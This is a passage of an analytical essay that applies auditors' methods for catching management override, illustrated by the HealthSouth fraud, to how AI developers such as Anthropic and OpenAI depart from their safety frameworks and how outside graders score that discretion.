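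The IAASB also requires auditors who find signs of bias to re-evaluate the estimates as a whole. A company might make five estimates, each with a reasonable range of $2 million either side of the midpoint. Its managers could add $10 million to profit by choosing the most favorable end every time, and no single estimate would look wrong.

**Examining the business reason for unusual transactions.** The remaining danger is a transaction that has genuine documents and proper approval but is meant to mislead. For example, a company might sell a building to a friendly buyer just before the year ends and buy it back in January. Auditors read the contract, check whether the right people authorised the deal, and consider whether the other party could afford it. They then ask why the company made the deal. Warning signs on the PCAOB's list include needless complexity, an undisclosed connection with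 the other party, a deal that lets the company hit a financial target, and managers who care more about the deal's accounting treatment than its substance.

Auditors do not always perform these procedures well. Bramwell (2025) reported in *PCAOB Puts Spotlight on Journal Entries in Latest ‘Audit Focus’* that PCAOB staff were still finding many deficiencies in how auditors tested journal entries. The law firm King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists common failures, including not checking that the set of entries was complete and not testing any of the entries that met the auditor's own criteria for fraud.

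### HealthSouth and the entries too small to question

HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation and surgery centres, shows how managers can exploit an audit they can predict. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its founder, Richard Scrushy, in March 2003. According to its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999 to meet Wall Street analysts' expectations.

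| Period | Actual pre-tax earnings ($ million) | Reported ($ million) | Overstatement ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −191 | 230 | 421 |
| 2000 | 194 | 559 | 365 |
| 2001 | 9 | 434 | 425 |
| First half of 2002 | 157 | 340 | 183 |

The SEC alleged that senior officers showed Scrushy each quarter how far the real results fell short, and that Scrushy told them to "fix it". Senior accounting staff then held what they called "family meetings" to decide on false entries. They mostly altered the contractual adjustment, an account that estimated the difference between what HealthSouth billed for a treatment and what insurers would pay. The company subtracted this amount from revenue, so a lower estimate meant higher earnings. Because the account consisted of estimates, it left a limited paper trail.

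Every false increase in earnings needed a matching entry elsewhere in the accounts. By 1999 at the latest, the staff were creating fictitious assets at individual facilities under the label "AP Summary". They knew that the outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's assets only above a certain dollar amount, so they kept each addition below it. They also varied the amounts, because identical additions at every facility would have looked suspicious.

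By September 2002, about $800 million of HealthSouth's assets, or 10 percent of the total, were fictitious. Spread evenly across its more than 1,800 facilities, that is less than $445,000 each, or about $30,000 a quarter since the start of 1999. The fraud could look trivial at every facility even though it was enormous for the company as a whole.

Some of the signs that auditors now look for were visible inside HealthSouth. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2003, Diana Henze, who was in charge of combining the company's accounts, described closed-door meetings of senior finance staff at the end of the quarter. Afterwards she would get a call asking her to reopen the accounting period for more entries. Reopening a period was not unusual, but this could happen three or four times in a quarter, and earnings then jumped. The company's chief internal auditor testified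 that she had access to the books of individual facilities but not to the corporate books.

American Medical News (2005) reported that at least 18 former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty to charges related to the accounting. Scrushy pleaded not guilty, and a federal jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2005. In 2009 an Alabama judge found him liable in a shareholders' civil suit and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Accounting Today's *HealthSouth to Pay $100M in Deal with SEC* reported that the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle with the SEC, which had by then raised its estimate of the overstatement to $2.7 billion.

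A fixed cut-off makes sense when auditors are looking for honest errors, because small errors matter less and do not usually all point the same way. But managers who know the cut-off can keep false entries below it, so auditors also need to be unpredictable. They can test some items below the cut-off, visit a site without warning or count stock on an unexpected date. If auditors had made surprise visits to a few HealthSouth facilities and asked to see the assets behind "AP Summary", they could have exposed entries that no size-based test would select. Reviewing earlier contractual adjustments might also have revealed that insurers kept paying less than the accounts implied.

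For most of this period, HealthSouth's auditors were not yet required to perform the three procedures, which entered US standards in late 2002, when the AICPA issued the standard that the PCAOB later took over as AS 2401. The procedures might not have been enough anyway. When the auditors questioned one fictitious asset, staff altered a real invoice from another facility and gave it to them, according to the SEC. When the auditors asked for a list of a facility's assets, staff replaced "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset that did not exist there. The PCAOB concedes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in this, and that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive.

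### What the revised international standard changes

*ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to companies with calendar financial years in the audits of their 2027 accounts. When the IAASB published the standard, it encouraged countries to consider adopting it early. The AICPA (2025) proposed its own revised fraud standard that July.

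The revision keeps the three procedures and the rule that override is always a significant risk. Its fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, lists stronger requirements on journal entries, bias in estimates and unpredictability. The main change for journal entries is that auditors must obtain evidence that they have the complete set of entries and adjustments before choosing which to test. A careful sample helps little if managers have left the false entries out of the file. Auditors must also determine whether they need to test entries from throughout the year, which they only had to consider under the old standard.

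The review of last year's estimates moves to the planning stage, so its results can influence the rest of the audit. Auditors must also avoid designing tests that favour evidence supporting management's account or exclude evidence against it. Before finishing, they must "stand back" and ask whether their view of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. Few audits will have used these changes before 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they catch more overrides.

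### How often executives are involved

COSO commissioned the best-known studies of fraud in US company accounts. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2010), by Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, examined 347 cases of alleged fraud at public companies that appeared in SEC enforcement documents from 1998 to 2007. The SEC alleged some level of involvement by the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89 percent of them, compared with 83 percent in COSO's earlier study, which covered 1987 to 1997. These are only allegations, and the SEC may be readier to pursue a case when it can name a senior officer. Even so, the figures suggest that fraud in published accounts is not mainly a problem of junior staff.

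*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) uses a broader sample that includes theft and corruption. For the report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveyed fraud investigators online between July and September 2025. Each described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and used 2,402, excluding unfinished investigations and cases in which the investigator was not reasonably sure who was responsible.

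Investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of cases, second to a lack of controls at 33 percent. The share for override was the same in the ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations* (2024). Override accounted for about a fifth of cases at every rank, including frauds by ordinary employees, so the ACFE's category is wider than management override. The 19 percent is therefore not the share of cases in which executives overrode controls.

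The differences by rank are much larger in the size and length of the frauds:

| Rank of the main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Executives committed fewer of the reported frauds than employees did, but the typical loss was more than nine times as large and the fraud lasted almost three times as long. This fits the auditors' argument that authority makes fraud easier to hide, although executives also have access to more money. The ACFE and COSO figures for executive involvement differ so much partly because COSO studied false financial statements, which were involved in only 6 percent of the ACFE's cases.

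Both samples contain only detected fraud. They leave out executives who successfully hid an override, so the true share of frauds committed by executives could be higher. They also leave out companies where no fraud occurred, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that an executive will override a control in a given year. The case for always testing for override therefore rests more on executives' position than on any measured rate.

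### Counterparts in an AI safety framework

A reviewer with access to a developer's internal records could adapt these procedures to a safety framework, because they examine how managers reached a result.

The counterpart of a journal entry is a change to the record used to make a release decision, such as a test score, the settings of a test, a threshold or a required safeguard. The reviewer would first obtain a complete list of changes from the company's systems, rather than rely on a summary by the people who made the decision. The reviewer would then examine changes made in the last days before launch, changes made by people who do not usually make them, and tests repeated until a score fell just below a threshold. Engineers often have good reason to fix a faulty test late, so the reviewer would look for an explanation written when the change was made.

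A company's judgement that a model has or has not crossed a threshold is comparable to an accounting estimate. A year later, a reviewer could compare such judgements with what better tests, outside researchers and actual misuse had revealed. Suppose four of a company's judgements proved wrong, and all four had made release easier. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be one in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The pattern would not prove bad faith, but it would be a reason to examine the next judgement more closely.

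The method works less well for estimates of catastrophic risk. A bank learns within a few years how many of its loans failed. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and none occurs, the true chance could still have been 1 in 20.

Exceptional releases correspond to unusual transactions. Examples include a release that OpenAI's CEO approves without the Safety Advisory Group, one that relies on a marginal-risk clause, or early access for a favoured customer before the usual review is complete. Each may be within the rules, just as a year-end property sale may be. The reviewer would ask what purpose the exception served, whether the explanation matches internal messages from the time, and whether the exception also helped the company meet a launch date or beat a competitor.

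Minor model updates could also escape review, as HealthSouth's small entries did. OpenAI and Anthropic both require less review for updates they judge to be minor. A developer could release ten modest updates, none of which triggers a review, and end up with a much more dangerous model. To catch this, a reviewer could compare the latest model with the last one that was fully assessed, and test a few minor updates chosen without notice.

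Reviewers of AI safety decisions would lack one advantage that auditors have. Double-entry bookkeeping forced HealthSouth's staff to invent $800 million of assets to match their invented earnings, and someone could have checked whether those assets existed. An executive who wrongly declares a safeguard sufficient does not have to falsify a matching record. A reviewer would therefore depend heavily on test logs and written advice that staff created before they knew what the executive would decide.

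## The developers' view: leaders need room to depart from written commitments

AI developers have a serious argument for keeping the discretion that auditors distrust. Their safety frameworks set requirements for models that nobody has built yet, and rivals may follow looser requirements or none, whereas accounting standards change slowly and apply to a company's competitors too. Anthropic made the fullest case for discretion in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

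### What Anthropic had promised about pausing

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Anthropic committed to pause work on more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the level they required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

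Anthropic presented its scaling policy as a promise that did not depend on other companies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps its most notable aspect. The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it "acceptable for ours to".

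Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that this exception later grew. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception was also in a footnote, while the first page still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

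### What version 3.0 changed

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general commitment to pause; delays only in certain competitive situations |
| If rivals are careless | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | No commitment to follow the strictest safeguards alone |
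| Safeguards for much more capable models | Define each level before training models at the level below | ASL-4 or higher, largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. The stronger protections it had expected to need later, such as security against theft by state-backed hackers, became recommendations.

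According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. The rewrite came two weeks later and left only a much higher threshold for automated research.

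The convenient timing does not show that Anthropic changed the policy to clear this model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who recalled discussions of a similar rewrite as early as January 2025. Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, although it had concluded that the old threshold did not require one.

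In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, it had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the policy did not require it. Neither statement restores the promise, because Anthropic could still choose not to pause.

### Why rules written in advance can fail

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would give clear warnings, but its biology tests gave ambiguous results. Its models began to pass most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high, since answering questions about biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. The company had put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 as a precaution.

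Rules about testing can also become outdated. Version 1.0 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. The tests were supposed to give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous, so that it could not become dangerous between two rounds of testing. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, because it could not predict it confidently with its techniques.

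Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late. The delay gave staff time to get better at drawing out the models' full abilities, so meeting the deadline would have produced a worse test. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the testing interval from three months to six. But the same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, a mistake in execution that a looser rule would not have fixed.

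A written requirement may also be impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that level 5, RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the example gives limited support, because Anthropic had not committed to level 5. For its highest research threshold, version 2.2 required at least protection against state-level thieves, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's level 4, and said only that Anthropic might need more.

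Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, saw no plausible way to achieve even protection against state-backed attacks in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky also argued that the promise to pause was distorting the company's judgement about risk. Anthropic would have to stop if it found that a model had crossed a threshold, so everyone involved had a reason to find that the model had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt this pressure. This is the developers' best argument, because auditors also worry about biased estimates. A rigid rule can bias the measurements, and outsiders will find that harder to see than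 an openly declared exception.

Removing the pause reduces this pressure but does not end it. Under version 3.0, admitting that the industry's risk is high can still bring bad publicity and extra scrutiny from the board. A general judgement about risks and benefits may also be easier to distort than a test result.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gave a collective-action problem as the main reason for the rewrite. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer's models. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence how the technology develops. A pause that reduces the risk from the company's own models could therefore increase the total risk. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough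 to prepare for.

The argument against pausing works only if a careful company's pause would increase the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 4, for a total of 5. A pause removes the company's 1 point, but its rivals may become more dangerous without its research and example. If their contribution rises to 4.5 points, the total still falls from 5 to 4.5. The pause increases the total risk only if their contribution rises above 5 points.

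Nobody has measured either quantity. The company's presence may also make rivals hurry, in which case pausing would reduce the rivals' contribution. The argument could be right, but the company has to estimate whether it applies in a given month, and it earns money if the answer is to continue.

Other leaders share the concern. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American developers and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

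Karnofsky doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. He believes that some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity, so setting a good example would not work. He also expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. Williams and Freund think a pause could instead be a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it might prompt governments to act. No frontier developer has tested either prediction with a long and costly pause.

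Besides pausing alone or carrying on, developers could pause together. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had already proposed a scheme in which tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger pauses across several developers. Anthropic moved towards this idea after the rewrite. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of the company's research institute, had discussed a coordinated pause in which developers could verify that rivals had stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

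These steps partly answer another objection from Williams and Freund, who argued in March that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. In June, Amodei wrote that the transparency laws and similar measures the company had favoured were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he now wanted mandatory testing for several severe risks.

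### OpenAI's shorter case

OpenAI has explained its own discretion in much less detail. In its April 2025 announcement, it presented the marginal-risk clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The implied reasoning is that a safeguard protects the public less once people can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. OpenAI's clause applies only after another developer has released a high-risk system, whereas Anthropic's old exception could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold.

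OpenAI's stated reason for leaving final decisions to its leadership is that the Safety Advisory Group should not be able to block a decision by delay. This reason appears in the framework, and the announcement gives no other. A better defence would be that somebody has to weigh the group's advice against benefits and dangers outside its expertise, and that a named chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a committee. This would justify letting one person make the final decision after hearing the advice, but not letting that person skip the advice.

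### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky separately defends version 3.0, partly on the ground that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and says that a voluntary pause by individual companies was never one of his main goals. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue in some circumstances if others would not stop. Karnofsky saw the first policy as a draft to improve with experience, and thinks people should judge a change by whether it makes the policy better. He accepts that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

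Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that breaking a promise does harm even if the company had the right to revise it. People relied on what Anthropic's staff said. He quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka's account of private conversations is hard to check, but Thomas conceded that many employees had made the commitments sound more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

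Mowshowitz also disputes that version 3.0 was a natural development of the old exception. That exception applied when a rival had gone first, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the danger. He thinks Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. This slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead and cannot show that it has contained the risk. But he is right that version 3.0 lets Anthropic proceed in some cases the old exception did not cover.

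Even so, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to use it. Habryka goes further, calling the old policy unworkable and arguing that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though the company should answer for breaking its promise. Karnofsky also argues for acting early, because a company that dropped its promise on the day it became inconvenient would teach its rivals that such promises mean nothing. Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure and published its reasons, so the change lacks the concealment that usually marks an override in COSO's sense.

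Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the last option, and they value the new Risk Reports because these cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

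They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that it would ever pause. Other developers may copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and Anthropic still largely assesses its own progress. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

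Some evidence suggests that firm requirements can work. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky concludes that a target motivates staff when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the later safety levels were not achievable. This supports choosing commitments more carefully. Williams and Freund suggest some that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

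### Who should hold the power to depart

The developers' arguments show that somebody needs the power to depart from a written commitment, but not that a chief executive should hold it alone. When tests are ambiguous, a decision depends more on judgement, which gives commercial pressure more room to influence it. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk, while OpenAI requires no such approval.

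In both of the developers' main examples, there was time to consult a board, so a need for speed would not have justified letting one person act alone. The uncertainty about biological weapons lasted many months, and Karnofsky spent about a year pressing for version 3.0. In an emergency, a company could let its chief executive tighten safeguards or stop a release immediately, but require a second approval to loosen safeguards. Developers might repeat their argument that a pause can also be dangerous, but a short pause is usually easier to reverse than a release, especially if the company has published the model's weights.

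The collective-action argument is also a poor reason for secrecy. It applies only to a company that would prefer everyone to slow down and continues because others will not. Governments and rivals cannot respond to that problem if they do not know that the company considers the risk high. Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause, its 2025 exception and OpenAI's current clause all provide for some public explanation. A company may have good reasons to withhold details about a rival's model or a security weakness, but it can give those details to its board and still announce that it has departed from its commitment.

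## The graders' view: discretion weakens a framework as a public commitment

Outside graders treat a safety framework as a promise to the public. A firm promise lets outsiders predict what the company will do and check later whether it did it. If executives can decide case by case how the promise applies, outsiders lose much of that ability, even when the company has good reasons for the flexibility. Graders broadly agree on this drawback but differ on how many marks a company should lose for it.

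### A rubric with no question about waivers

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed an early grading rubric, arguing that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, and graders give a framework a letter on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. The researchers illustrated the rubric with five invented frameworks and did not grade any real ones.

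An executive's power to waive a commitment would seem to belong under adherence, the category that covers feasibility, compliance and empowerment. None of its nine indicators mentions such a power, and its likely effect on the grades is uneven:

| Criterion | Indicators | Likely effect of a power to waive |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; the company's competence; resources | Could raise the grade, because a commitment is easier to meet if leaders can excuse the hard cases |
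| Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight | Mixed: ownership is clear if one person decides, but oversight is weak if nobody independent checks that person |
| Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy | Lowers the grade if leaders can disregard the safety staff |

The autonomy indicator comes closest to addressing management override. Alaga and colleagues ask whether the people who implement the framework are protected from interference by others with competing interests. Their example is the product team, but a chief executive who wants to launch on time has a competing interest too. The oversight indicator also helps, since they want the people who oversee the framework to be separate from those who implement it.

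Monitoring would miss most waivers because a waiver the framework permits is not a breach. If a framework said only that the chief executive may release any model he or she considers safe, the company could hardly fail to comply. The weakness would show up elsewhere in the rubric, under credibility, because following the rule would do little to keep risks acceptable, and under transparency, because readers could not tell what the company had promised.

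The way graders combine the marks can also change how frameworks rank. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, but suggest that anyone who wants one could multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. In a hypothetical case, a well-written framework that its leaders can easily set aside scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.2 for adherence and 0.9 for assurance. Its average of 0.67 is higher than that of a framework scoring 0.6 in every category, but its product is lower, at about 0.16 compared with 0.22. The suggested formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights change every framework's total by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking.

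Graders could apply the rubric through an expert survey, repeated rounds of grading and discussion, or an audit. Alaga and colleagues think an audit would be particularly useful for all three adherence criteria, because auditors could interview staff and see confidential records. A grader who has only the published text has to guess at much of the adherence grade.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

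In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard.

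Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have done much better with existing provisions.

SaferAI gives fewer marks for discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will", because it expects a framework to set out in advance how a company will respond to a danger. The scores do not always reflect this difference. OpenAI and xAI both scored 50 percent, the highest score any company received, on halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, while xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down"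 a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The governance scores show how a grader can reward the structure around a chief executive without penalising the chief executive's power very much:

| Governance criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 75% (six companies) |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
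| Advisory committee | 10% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 50% (OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA) |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% (G42) |

SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It gave 50 percent for the ability to challenge management, noting that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. If SaferAI's twenty governance criteria had equal weight, raising the second mark to 90 percent would add 2 points to OpenAI's governance score and half a point to its overall score. The real weights vary, but a reader who looked only at the overall score would learn almost nothing about the leaders' power to decide without the group.

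Most of the other companies did worse on independent checks. Eight of the twelve scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit. Even at Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, SaferAI was unsure whether the role was to make decisions or to challenge them. SaferAI also found it unclear at most companies who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's fault is different, because its framework clearly gives the decision to the chief executive.

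Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both revisions gave the companies more discretion. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August it said it "may notify" them, and it had dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability, but version 3.0 of its framework referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind had also said it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), but now said it may do so "if deemed necessary". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes and contrasted them with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with long public explanations.

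### Scores for documents, not conduct

SaferAI scored what the frameworks said, not what the companies did, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that writes a good framework. As an example of the gap between words and conduct, SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. A company can also get credit for having a process that works badly, such as an audit by people without the right expertise.

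The choice of evidence affects the rankings. SaferAI ranked Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, partly because Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34 percent score does not apply to the policy now in force. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. It discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

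### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute published the results in July, and its website listed no later edition at the start of December.

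Two of the six domains bear most directly on leadership discretion. "Safety Frameworks" has four indicators, which follow SaferAI's four areas. The one on risk governance covers who makes decisions, who advises, who audits and who oversees. "Governance and Accountability" has one indicator on whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit and three on whistleblowing. These are the grades for the five companies that had published a framework:

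| Company | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | F |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, received a D− or an F for Safety Frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". The institute objects to the power itself and does not accuse anyone of misusing it, so it is using "override" in the everyday sense rather than COSO's.

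The evidence behind the grades also shows where discretion lies at other companies. Meta's April 2026 framework requires its Chief AI Officer to approve a model's deployment and gives the board general oversight but no stated power over that decision. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. xAI does not say who decides, and it accepts that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a test has identified. An outsider could identify the person responsible for a bad decision by name or title at Meta and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

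The panel's strongest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel is concerned that if each company may relax its standards when its rivals do, each can use another's lower standard as an excuse to lower its own. It wants companies to keep the pledge whatever their competitors do.

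The timing supports only part of this claim. OpenAI introduced its marginal-risk clause in April 2025 and Google DeepMind allowed similar reasoning that September, months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, so Anthropic's decision cannot have caused those two changes. The sequence is consistent with a gradual loosening of frameworks across the industry, but the companies may each have been responding to the same commercial pressure rather than to one another's frameworks.

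It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the grades. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much OpenAI's grade fell because its leaders can overrule the SAG. The institute also relies on public documents and on companies' answers to a survey, which it cannot verify. The index is not fully independent of SaferAI's study either. The institute's own panel set the grades, but the institute used SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain.

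### Should graders penalise all discretion?

The graders have not argued this out with one another, but their methods imply different answers. A grader could penalise every discretionary power, only powers that a company uses without disclosure, or only proven misuse. The choice would change the verdict on three cases:

| | OpenAI lets its CEO decide without the SAG | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and explains why | Google DeepMind stops naming its review councils |
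|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise all discretion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalise undisclosed discretion | Partly: the power is public, but its use may not be | No | Yes |
| Penalise only misuse | Only with evidence of an improper purpose | Only with evidence of an improper purpose | Only with evidence of an improper purpose |

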